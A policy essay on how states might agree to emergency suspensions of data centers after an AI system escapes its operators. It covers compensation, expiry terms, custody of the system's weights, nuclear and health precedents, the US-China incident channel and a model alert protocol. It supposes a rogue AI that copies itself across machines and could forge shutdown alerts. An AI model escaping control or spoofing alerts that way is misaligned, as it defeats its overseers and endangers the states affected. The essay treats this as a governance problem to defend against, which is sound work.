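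Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, mentions a stronger remedy from earlier proposals. States would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them could halt another's development by withholding its key. In a suspension, the requesting state's training clusters might need a new authorization from the host every day, which the host would stop sending if it found a breach. But this requires locks that the requesting state can't remove. Finke's own plan assumes that states will not have such locks and will comply mainly to protect their reputations.

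A cruder lock might be possible now. Large training runs need fast links among thousands of chips, while a few racks can usually answer customers' queries alone. Inspectors could remove the optical modules that connect the racks and store them in a third country. The requesting state could still serve its customers, but it would have to refit the modules before resuming large training runs, which would give the host time to respond. The state could get around this with spare modules, which are small and easy to hide.

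Spying is harder to prevent by agreement because the host can't see how another government uses what it has learned. An intelligence agency that knows the layout of a site's power supply can keep that knowledge for years. The better protection is to limit what inspectors collect, as managed access already does, and to make what they do collect go out of date. The host can change every password and encryption key on the last day, close the accounts it opened for the emergency, and keep the inspectors' meters when they leave.

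Limits on the use of inspection data work better when the host can detect violations. For instance, the requesting state could agree not to impose penalties based on any smuggled chips that inspectors find. If it then cited the inspectors' count to justify sanctions, the breach would be obvious and it could lose its deposit. But it might instead wait a few months and claim to have learned about the chips from another source. The host would be better protected if, before the inspection, the requesting state had to list the smuggled chips it already knew about, because its knowledge of any others would then be presumed to come from the inspectors.

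A deposit offers little protection against military attack. A government that expects to gain $10 billion by destroying or seizing a rival's AI industry won't be deterred by the loss of $1 billion. The attacker may also be a neighbor that has promised nothing. The host should therefore try to preserve its defenses by running air defense and network security on machines outside the suspended sites. Containment requires the host to disconnect all the named sites at once, but it could return machines to service in groups as the joint technical team clears them, starting with those it needs for defense.

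Foreign engineers may add some protection. If the requesting state has its own people working in the host's data centers, it has another reason not to bomb those data centers and to warn the host of attacks by others. A host that fears espionage may not think this protection justifies having more foreigners on site.

### Terms that end by themselves

Iraq's experience supports the fear of a suspension without end. The UN sanctions imposed after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 had no expiry date. Lifting them required a new Security Council decision, so the United States or Britain could keep them in force with a veto. Pauly quotes Saddam Hussein complaining to his advisers in 1998 that Iraq had carried out 95 percent of what the UN demanded and might need ten more years for the rest. Pauly argues that Iraq stopped cooperating with inspectors that year because it expected punishment whatever it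 did. He admits that his theory doesn't explain why Iraq let inspectors back in late 2002, when it had no better assurances and faced a much larger threat.

Under automatic expiry, the suspension ends unless the host agrees to renew it. If the requesting state could instead prolong the halt alone, and the host saw a 50 percent chance of this at the end of each 14-day term, the expected length would be 28 days and the expected direct cost would double from $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion. At 80 percent, the expected length would be 70 days and the cost $3 billion. By giving up the power to prolong the halt alone, the requesting state lowers the host's expected cost of consenting without spending anything.

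Finke has studied how a longer agreement might end, using the example of a cap on the computing power that NATO members and China may use to train an AI model. He surveyed earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that defined the conditions under which its restrictions would no longer be needed. They mainly set out how a state can leave early. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea invoked that right in 2003, and many other members still don't recognize its withdrawal.

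Finke recommends a term of five years, during which the parties set up a new body to propose the conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would have to accept them. If they couldn't agree by the end of the term, they could extend the limits for two years or end them. A state could leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built large AI data center so far took about that long, and members would need time to stay ahead of an outside state that had started building one.

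An emergency suspension could borrow this structure, but with much shorter periods. The terms in the last column are illustrative.

| Provision | Finke's agreement | Emergency suspension |
|---|---|---|
| First term | 5 years | 14 days |
| Who proposes the conditions for easing limits | A new body set up during the term | The joint technical team, by day 3 |
| Who must accept them | The parties | The host and the requesting state |
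| If they cannot agree | 2 more years by agreement, or an end | 7 more days by agreement, or an end |
| Notice of withdrawal | 4 months | 48 hours |

Four months' notice is more than eight times as long as a 14-day suspension, so the host would in effect have no right to leave. Construction time is also irrelevant when the data centers already exist. The notice should be long enough for other states to protect themselves by blocking the host's network addresses and fixing the security holes that the system has used. Two days is a guess at how long that would take.

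Setting the restart conditions after the halt has begun suits an emergency, because on the first day nobody may know what would prove that the system is gone. But Finke warns that some conditions invite manipulation. If limits end after a period without AI incidents, anyone who wants to keep the limits can stage an incident. Similarly, if the host could restart after seven days without a sighting of the system, a rival would have a reason to fake a sighting on day six. Requiring operators to wipe and test every machine would be safer, since outsiders can't easily undo that work.

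Fixed terms have drawbacks too. Finke notes that developers who expect the limits to lapse can spend the term preparing to speed up, and that a known end date lets lobbyists organize around it. The greater danger in an emergency is that the term may end while the system is still running. The host could then regain the machines that the team has cleared, while those that have held the system stay disconnected until they are wiped. If those are 5 percent of its chips, the host can accept a longer wait for them. To keep any other machines disconnected, the requesting state would have to ask again, with whatever evidence it had gathered since its first request.

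The host may also want the right to restart early if the requesting state breaks its word. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties already lets a state suspend a treaty after a material breach by the other side. An emergency agreement would need to specify who decides whether a breach has occurred, because a host that wants its machines back could invent one. It might give neutral inspectors 24 hours to rule on a complaint. If the right to restart covered only cleared machines, the host would have little reason to hesitate before using it, and the requesting state would take the threat more seriously.

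### Who keeps the dangerous system

A host that switches off its data centers may still have the escaped system on its drives. The two states can delete that copy together, lock it so that neither can use it alone, or give it to a third party.

In witnessed deletion, experts from both states would watch operators overwrite the drives and then shred them. This is quick and final, but it destroys evidence and leaves the host without a sample to study if the system attacks again. It may also be unfair if an American company trained the model, because the company probably has the original weights and the host would be destroying something its rival keeps. The host could then reasonably demand that the company's copy be destroyed in the same way.

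Sealed storage preserves a sample. The operators encrypt the weights and split the key in two, for example by giving one state a random number and the other the difference between that number and the key. Neither part reveals anything by itself. The two states can open the file together if they later need to study the system. But either can refuse, which could be disastrous if a surviving copy attacked only one of them. Each time they open the file, someone in the room could also copy the weights.

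If a neutral custodian decided when to grant access, neither state could block the other's research. But the custodian would be guarding one of the most valuable files in the world, and a small neutral country may not be able to protect it from the intelligence services of large ones. The custodian could also be tempted to use the system.

Smallpox is an imperfect precedent. After the disease was eradicated, laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or handed them over, until only two official stores remained, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. The World Health Organization inspects both, and its member states have repeatedly postponed a decision to destroy the virus. In July 2014, some thirty years after the consolidation, workers near Washington found six forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storeroom, at least two of which contained live virus.

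Model weights are even easier to overlook or hide. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The possibility of a hidden copy weakens all three arrangements. A state that has secretly kept a copy loses nothing by deleting another, doesn't need the second half of a key, and can ignore the custodian. An honest state that deletes its only copy is less prepared to defend itself against a hidden one. Deletion is most attractive when both sides are fairly sure that no other copies exist. If they suspect hidden ones, they have more reason to keep a sealed copy for defense.

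### Iran's suspension of 2003–05

In October 2003 Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend uranium enrichment in return for talks and the prospect of easier access to technology. The parties soon disagreed about what the suspension covered, and Iran did not stop making centrifuge parts until April 2004. Two months later IRNA's *Rowhani Discusses Iran's Nuclear Program* (2004) quoted Iran's chief negotiator, Hassan Rouhani, saying that Iran would reconsider suspending activities other than enrichment. An agreement in Paris that November extended the suspension to uranium conversion, the step that turns processed ore into gas for centrifuges.

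Iran's conversion plant near Isfahan was unfinished when the talks began. Rouhani said in a speech to senior officials that Iran was installing equipment there while it talked to the Europeans in Tehran, and that the calm atmosphere had allowed it to complete the work (Rouhani, 2005). RFE/RL reports that the Iranian journal *Rahbord* printed the speech, *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier*, in September 2005.

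Western critics have treated this as a confession that Iran used the talks as cover. A more charitable reading is that Iran did stop enriching, and that the 2003 promise, as Iran understood it, did not cover the work at Isfahan. Rouhani also had reason to emphasize Iran's gains, because hard-liners accused him of conceding too much. According to The Iran Primer's *Rouhani in his own words*, he said in the same speech that Iran never wanted a bomb and could have avoided problems by being more open from the start.

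Iran complained that it had received very little. By the spring of 2005, the main American gestures were to stop vetoing Iran's application to join the World Trade Organization and to say it would consider licensing spare parts for airliners. The Europeans made a fuller offer in August, which Iran rejected as insulting. Iran restarted the Isfahan plant within days and resumed enrichment early in 2006. Because the suspension had no fixed end date, Iran could not tell how long it was expected to wait for a better offer, and the Europeans had no clear deadline for making one.

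Pauly adds that Iran had also scaled back secret weapons work in 2003, after the American invasion of Iraq, without receiving any assurances. But it gave up only part of that work and moved toward activities it could more easily deny. If Pauly is right, a host under a severe threat might switch off its known sites and hide the rest.

### Libya's disarmament and the war of 2011

Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, gave up the country's nuclear weapons program in December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with the United States and Britain. Pauly thinks that fear caused by the invasion of Iraq, a common explanation for the decision, mattered but was not enough. In his account, Qaddafi suspected that the talks were a trap and that admitting to the program would give Washington a reason to attack Libya too.

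The American and British governments calmed Qaddafi partly by showing him what they already knew. In October 2003 they intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. They told the Libyans privately instead of announcing it, and within two weeks Libya admitted a technical team. In November they gave the Libyans a recording of a Libyan official discussing purchases with A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani head of a smuggling network. On a second visit the Libyans handed over designs for a warhead. When American troops captured Saddam Hussein on December 13, Qaddafi hesitated again and went ahead only after a half-hour call from the British prime minister, Tony Blair.

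The promises lasted about seven years. In 2006, Britain and Libya signed a letter in which each promised not to use force against the other. In 2011, during an uprising in Libya, Britain and the United States joined an air campaign that helped overthrow Qaddafi, whom rebels then killed. Pauly compared the memoirs of officials who took part in the American decision and found that the 2003 bargain hardly came up. A few junior staff members warned that countries like Iran might conclude they needed nuclear weapons, but the discussion moved on.

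Pauly considers the intervention a breach of the bargain, while Cebul and colleagues say only that the United States "arguably" went back on its assurances. The governments that intervened pointed to a Security Council resolution authorizing force to protect civilians, and they could argue that the bargain had never given Libya the right to attack its own people. North Korea's foreign ministry said that the United States had coaxed Libya into disarming and then attacked it.

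This record contains no evidence that the United States and Britain were planning in 2003 to attack Libya later. When a new crisis arose under a new president, the earlier promise had little influence. Libya also could not take back what it had given up, because all the equipment from Khan's network had left the country by September 2004. A host that suspends for 14 days takes a smaller risk, since it keeps its chips and the same leaders will probably still be in office when the halt ends. But handing over its only copy of the system would be as permanent as Libya's concession.

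### The Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, though Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia for dismantling. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 5, 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic pressure against it. The last warheads left in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in February 2022.

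Many Ukrainians regard the memorandum as a guarantee that all three powers failed to honor. American negotiators chose the word "assurances" for the English text because "guarantees" would have implied a duty to defend Ukraine. The only remedies were consultations and, if someone used or threatened to use nuclear weapons, an appeal to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. When Ukraine asked for consultations in 2014, Russia did not attend.

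Russia's leaders have denied breaking the agreement. President Putin suggested in 2014 that the change of government in Kyiv had created a new state, to which Russia owed nothing. His foreign minister later claimed that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons, but the text rules out any force except in self-defense or as the UN Charter otherwise allows.

Analysts also disagree about what Ukraine gave up. Some think a nuclear-armed Ukraine would have deterred Russia. Others reply that Ukraine could not have launched the missiles without the codes, would have struggled to maintain the warheads, and would have lost Western aid by keeping them. Either way, Russia forfeited no deposit or legal right when it broke its word. It had also taken custody of the weapons, so Ukraine could not take them back in response.

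A written promise like this one would do little for a host that fears invasion. The host in a suspension would at least keep the means to restart, which would help it respond if a rival resumed training or a requesting state tried to prolong the halt. Restarting would not protect it from an invasion, so a host with a hostile neighbor may reasonably insist on exempting its defense computing from the suspension.

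## Protocols agreed before an emergency

States need time to negotiate compensation rates, inspectors and expiry dates, and they may have none once an AI system has escaped. They could settle these terms beforehand in a protocol, a written procedure that fixes who may ask for a suspension, how the host responds and when the halt ends. A protocol can shorten the delay and make it less embarrassing to agree, though it cannot show that a particular danger is real.

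### What agreeing early adds

Before an emergency, no government knows whether it will be requesting a suspension or being asked to carry one out. Suppose ten states are equally likely to be the host, and the harm would cost each of them as much as it costs the host in the earlier example. Once the emergency begins, the host would gain $0.4 billion by complying but give up $2.1 billion, so it refuses. A year earlier, each state has only a one-in-ten chance of being the host in any given emergency. If all ten promise to comply and keep their promises, each can expect to gain $0.4 billion per emergency at an average cost of $0.21 billion. All ten are therefore better off making the promise, though any of them may regret it if it turns out to be the host.

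The bargain depends on states having fairly equal chances of being the host. With these figures, a state gains only if it expects to be the host in fewer than 19 percent of emergencies (0.4 / 2.1). The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters that researchers have identified, so it would expect to be the host far more often and might stay out unless the others paid it. A country with no data centers would join gladly, but its promise would be worth little because it would have nothing to suspend.

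Early agreement also saves time on matters unrelated to the danger, such as visas for the experts and the legal power to give operators orders. OpenAI and its outside investigators had a good relationship, but they did not agree on terms until 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. If the number of copies of an escaped system doubled every day, there would be sixteen times as many after four days of talks.

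A leader who suspends under a protocol can also tell voters that the country is keeping a promise. Lithuania's government closed the Ignalina nuclear plant on the date set in its EU accession treaty, although most voters wanted it to stay open. But the argument is weaker when a predecessor made the promise. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran under a president who had campaigned against it.

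### Existing plans stop short of a suspension

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend "off-the-shelf" treaties, which governments draft in calm times and adopt when a crisis makes agreement possible. Their example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of refrigerant gases. A US-led draft had existed for years before governments were ready to adopt it. For AI, states would first settle the scope, main duties and wording, then write the rest in modules so they could pick those that fit the crisis. They would also define in advance the conditions under which national authorities gain emergency powers.

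The plan defers decisions on enforcement, burden-sharing and the limits of sovereignty until governments approve the treaty. That is sensible for rules meant to follow a crisis, but a state asked to switch off the data centers it hosts will raise those questions immediately.

There is also no agreed trigger for an emergency response. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for one, and they say AI companies' safety frameworks are inconsistent in how they escalate risks. They want developers to define the escalation steps and rehearse them regularly.

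China has gone further at home. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes how Chinese law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases. Authorities first try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, then watch for signs of trouble and issue warnings, then deal with the emergency itself, and finally repair the damage. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. The national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

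A Chinese official who received a request to suspend would therefore have a domestic procedure to start from. But the guidelines tell companies how to protect their own services, and Zhang and colleagues say that China's present rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. Their proposal, that developers commit in advance to safety measures at given levels of capability, belongs to the first two phases. They compare it to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, whereas a suspension protocol, like a fire escape, is for use once an emergency has begun.

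Their survey of reporting deadlines shows another gap. California gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. If a company waits until the deadline, its own government may learn of an escape days after a foreign government does.

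### The US-Chinese incident channel

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the delegations, with Washington sending technical experts and Beijing sending political and foreign policy officials. The channel did not continue under the next US administration, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes mainly to how the American side had staffed it. Presidents Trump and Xi did not agree to start a new dialogue until May 2026, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026).

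In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, proposed a system for their countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, discuss the proposal in the context of the two countries' rivalry and accusations of AI theft. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, the notices could cover rogue AI detected anywhere in the world and any act by an autonomous system that the other side might mistake for an attack.

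After the presidents met in Washington later that month, the two governments announced a "bilateral communication channel". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. They are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "SI", for superintelligence, and the Chinese one uses "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. An investor quoted in The Straits Times asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would operate the channel on each side.

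Progress since then has been slow. On November 10, Bessent still described the channel as a plan (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A few days later VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the channel was not yet operational and that the governments had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterwards that at least minimal safeguards would be good, but when asked what they might be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The next day he announced "joint guardrails" without giving details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In its account of the talks, China promised more cooperation on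 AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. VOA reports that Bessent later said the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement from the talks includes this.

As of early December, neither government is known to have announced that the channel is open. The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where the two presidents are expected to hold a fourth meeting, according to The Standard's *US warns recent Beijing rules make China 'riskier' for firms* (2026).

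Even a working channel would not oblige either country to switch anything off, because the published terms cover only communication. A state can promise to warn others, answer their calls, admit their experts or suspend its computing, and each promise is harder to make than the one before. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", so a duty to suspend would probably have to start among other states or in a very limited form.

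The channel is also limited to what the governments know. Leading American companies have signed a White House accord that commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but Delo points out that it does not require them to tell regulators and sets no deadline.

### What happened to earlier promises to warn and to answer

The Soviet Union said nothing in public about the Chernobyl explosion of April 26, 1986, until the evening of April 28, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted two conventions, on early notification of nuclear accidents and on assistance. They could move this fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. This supports the case for preparing texts before an emergency.

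When an accident could send significant radioactive material across a border, the notification convention requires a state to immediately tell any country that may be affected. Under the assistance convention, a state can ask other members for help, and each one asked must promptly say whether it can provide any. The country receiving help directs the foreign experts, and the convention covers their legal immunity and the reimbursement of costs. A joint technical team could use much of this text almost unchanged.

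Neither convention obliges anyone to shut down a reactor. The duty to notify also depends on a government admitting that it had an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and measurements suggested it came from the southern Urals. Russia denied an accident at its Mayak plant there, and no state has accepted responsibility. An AI protocol should therefore let the victims of a system raise the alarm, since the host may not know about the harm or may not admit it.

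The International Health Regulations offer a better model for the trigger. A government that learns of an unusual outbreak asks four questions: whether the effects are serious, whether the event is unexpected, whether it may spread abroad, and whether it may lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours. Officials can answer these questions without agreeing on what a pandemic is. For AI, the questions might be whether a system is acting against its operators' instructions, whether it has reached machines the operators don't run, whether it could cause serious harm, and whether the operators have failed to stop it.

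A government that reports a health threat promptly can face travel restrictions as a result, as South Africa did in 2021. On November 24, it told the WHO about the coronavirus variant later called Omicron. Within two days, Britain, the European Union and the United States had announced restrictions on travelers from southern Africa, although the WHO advised against travel bans. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its skill in detecting variants. Dutch authorities later found Omicron in samples taken on November 19 and 23, before the South African report.

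The regulations permit stricter measures than the WHO advises, but a government that significantly interferes with travel must give its reasons within 48 hours. The WHO can ask it to reconsider but cannot overrule it. Governments that imposed the bans could argue that they gained time, and it is hard to know whether the bans discouraged anyone from reporting later variants. Still, other countries might block all of a host's internet traffic after it reports an escaped AI system. A protocol can reduce fear of this if members promise to limit their countermeasures to the named sites while the host cooperates.

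A state may also decline to answer. On February 4, 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. The US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and China refused. Its defense ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for talks. A direct telephone link had connected the two militaries since 2008, but their defense ministers did not have another substantive conversation until April 2024.

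The link worked, but China showed its displeasure by choosing not to use it. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, but a memorandum won't ensure that either side answers. Silence is most likely when relations are worst, so a protocol has to specify what happens if nobody answers.

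### Making consent less embarrassing

Political cost accounts for only $0.3 billion of the example host's $1.7 billion shortfall. Removing it would not win consent by itself, but it could be enough once evidence or compensation has brought the host close to agreeing.

One way to make consent easier is to have a neutral body issue the request. In the remarks KJZZ reported, Trump also said he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad. If Washington then asked Malaysia to switch off a data center, Malaysians could easily suspect that the motive was industrial policy. They might find the request easier to accept from a technical office that sent the same notice to every country with infected sites, including the United States.

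European aviation worked this way when a volcano erupted in Iceland in April 2010. Britain's weather service published maps of the ash cloud, and each government closed its own airspace. Airlines canceled about 100,000 flights, but no government appeared to be taking orders from another. The accepted rule was to avoid all ash. After several days of mounting losses and complaints from airlines, regulators agreed on a level that aircraft could tolerate. An AI office that set its threshold too low would come under the same pressure. Its notices would also arouse more suspicion than the ash forecasts, which nobody thought were helping a rival.

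Governments can also comply quietly. In October 1962 the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba, and President Kennedy secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. The missiles in Turkey were gone by April 1963, and his administration denied there had been a deal. Secrecy let Kennedy make a concession he thought his allies and voters would not accept.

Four hundred megawatts of idle data centers are harder to hide, since customers notice within minutes. American listed companies must generally disclose a serious cyber incident within four business days of judging it material, unless the attorney general approves a delay. But a government could keep the foreign request quiet by ordering the halt under its own cybersecurity law and describing the foreign experts as invited advisers. The requesting state could help by sending its alert privately and giving the host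 a few hours to announce the measure as its own. If the request leaked, though, voters might object more to the concealment than they would have to the halt.

The two governments could also describe the same halt differently in public, as Washington and Beijing did with "SI" and "AI". But in 2012 the United States and North Korea announced a moratorium in separate statements that differed in substance, and the deal collapsed within weeks. Both sides should therefore sign a single text that sets out the operational terms, however each presents it at home.

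### A model protocol

The protocol below is an illustrative synthesis. No government or institute has proposed it in this form, and the times are guesses. It assumes a small, neutral secretariat staffed around the clock, which does not yet exist.

| Clock | Step | Who decides | If a party stays silent | If the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Alert | The requesting state's duty officer, who notifies the host and the secretariat | If the host has not replied by hour 1, the secretariat tries two other contacts; at hour 3 the alert counts as delivered | The sender can withdraw it without penalty until hour 6 |
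| Hour 6 | Evidence package | The requesting state chooses the evidence; the secretariat checks it against a list | If no package arrives, the alert lapses | The host answers with records that contradict it |
| Hour 12 | Partial isolation for up to 72 hours | A host official named in advance | Operators disconnect the named sites under a standing order | The sites reconnect as soon as the team clears them |
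| Hour 24 | Dispatch of the team | Both governments, from an approved list | The secretariat fills empty places from the list | The team signs a negative finding, which the host may publish |
| Hour 84 | Short suspension, until day 14 | The host's head of government, after the team's first finding | No suspension; isolation continues for 48 hours if the team has confirmed that the system is present, and otherwise lapses | No suspension |
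| Day 10 | Review | Both governments, on the team's report | The suspension ends on day 14 | The suspension ends within a day |
| Daily from day 2 | Payment | The secretariat, from meter readings | The requesting state's deposit pays out automatically | The host keeps the money |
| Day 14 or earlier | Restart | The host, for machines the team has cleared | Cleared machines restart; the rest stay offline until wiped | Every machine restarts at once |

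If a government does not respond during the first three days, when a halt costs little and is easy to reverse, the machines stop. If it does not respond after that, the halt lapses, with two exceptions. Isolation continues for another 48 hours if the team has confirmed that the system is present, and machines that the team has not cleared stay offline until operators wipe them. A government can refuse the isolation by cancelling the standing order with one message before hour 12, but someone has to sign that message and defend it later.

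The evidence comes before the isolation because a warning alone would not persuade the host. In the earlier example, the host would accept a three-day halt only if it put the chance of real danger at 2.1 percent or higher. Paying the rent for those days under the protocol and cutting the political cost from $0.3 billion to $0.1 billion would lower that threshold to 1.5 percent. A rival's warning raises the host's estimate only to 1.1 percent, but a positive first check of the evidence raises it to 2.2 percent.

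With automatic isolation, a hacker or the escaped system itself could shut down a country's data centers by forging an alert. Operators should therefore act only on alerts signed by both the requesting state and the secretariat, using devices that are never connected to a network. The host would also deposit a list of systems that stay connected whatever happens, such as hospital records and air defense.

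Some alerts will be false. Three days offline would cost the host in the example about $129 million, including $43 million in rent, if its other losses build up evenly. If only one alert in twenty were real, the members would lose about $2.6 billion for each real one. That is far below the $40 billion that one host in the example averts for itself by complying when the danger is real, although three days of isolation would avert less than a full suspension.

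The bigger problem is fatigue, since an official who has seen nineteen false alarms may cancel the twentieth alert even if it is real. Charging the requesting state for each false alarm gives it a reason to be careful. A state that sends three in a year could also lose automatic isolation and have to wait for the host's express consent. But heavy penalties would make governments hesitate to report a real danger, so the sender can withdraw an alert without penalty in the first six hours. The EU code's principle that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing would also help. Wilkinson and colleagues blame disputes about origins and fault for much of the failure to cooperate on COVID-19, so the team's first finding should leave out who let the system escape.

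### What makes a promise hold on the day

When an emergency comes, the chosen host in the ten-state example still gives up $1.7 billion more than it gains. If one breach ended the whole arrangement, a host that broke its word would lose an average benefit of $0.19 billion per future emergency, so it would have to expect about nine more emergencies for keeping its word to pay off. Mutual advantage is therefore too weak by itself, and the protocol also needs other measures, such as compensation and deposits that a party forfeits for a breach.

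Domestic law can help secure compliance. If the legislature has already authorized the standing order and named the official who carries it out, the state can comply without a new vote during a crisis. Career officials should run the system so that it doesn't lapse with a change of government, as the Geneva channel did. A future legislature can repeal the law, but repeal takes time and happens in public, which gives other members warning.

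Governments should also practice these protocols. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Al-Sayed describes maintain this habit by handling routine notices every week. Members of an AI protocol could send one another a harmless test alert each month and disconnect a small data center for an hour once a year. If a government missed several tests, the others would learn before an emergency that its promise was unreliable.

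Narrow duties may survive when broader ones fail. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, and soon stopped most of the notices it had sent under the treaty. But it said it would keep announcing ballistic missile launches, as a separate 1988 agreement required. States could likewise put the duty to warn and the duty to suspend in separate agreements, so that a government that withdraws from the suspension agreement is still bound to warn others.
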